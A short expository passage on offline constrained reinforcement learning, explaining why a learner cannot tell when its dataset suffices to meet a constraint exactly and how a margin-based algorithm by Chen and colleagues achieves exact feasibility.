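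The hard problem changes with N. For one fixed problem, a large enough dataset would identify the right action in every state, and the learner would meet the constraint exactly with high probability. But the learner can't know when the dataset is large enough, because that depends on a difference it has not yet detected. The theorem also doesn't cover a learner that knows a safe policy for some other reason, for example because it can leave a machine switched off.

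With a margin, a large enough dataset does suffice. In the same paper, Chen and colleagues give an algorithm that tightens the constraints slightly and, with high probability, returns a policy that satisfies all the original constraints exactly. The algorithm takes as input the margin and how well the dataset covers the best policy, and it requires that a strictly feasible policy exist among those the dataset covers. The number of recorded steps it needs grows with the inverse square of the margin, as it does with a simulator.
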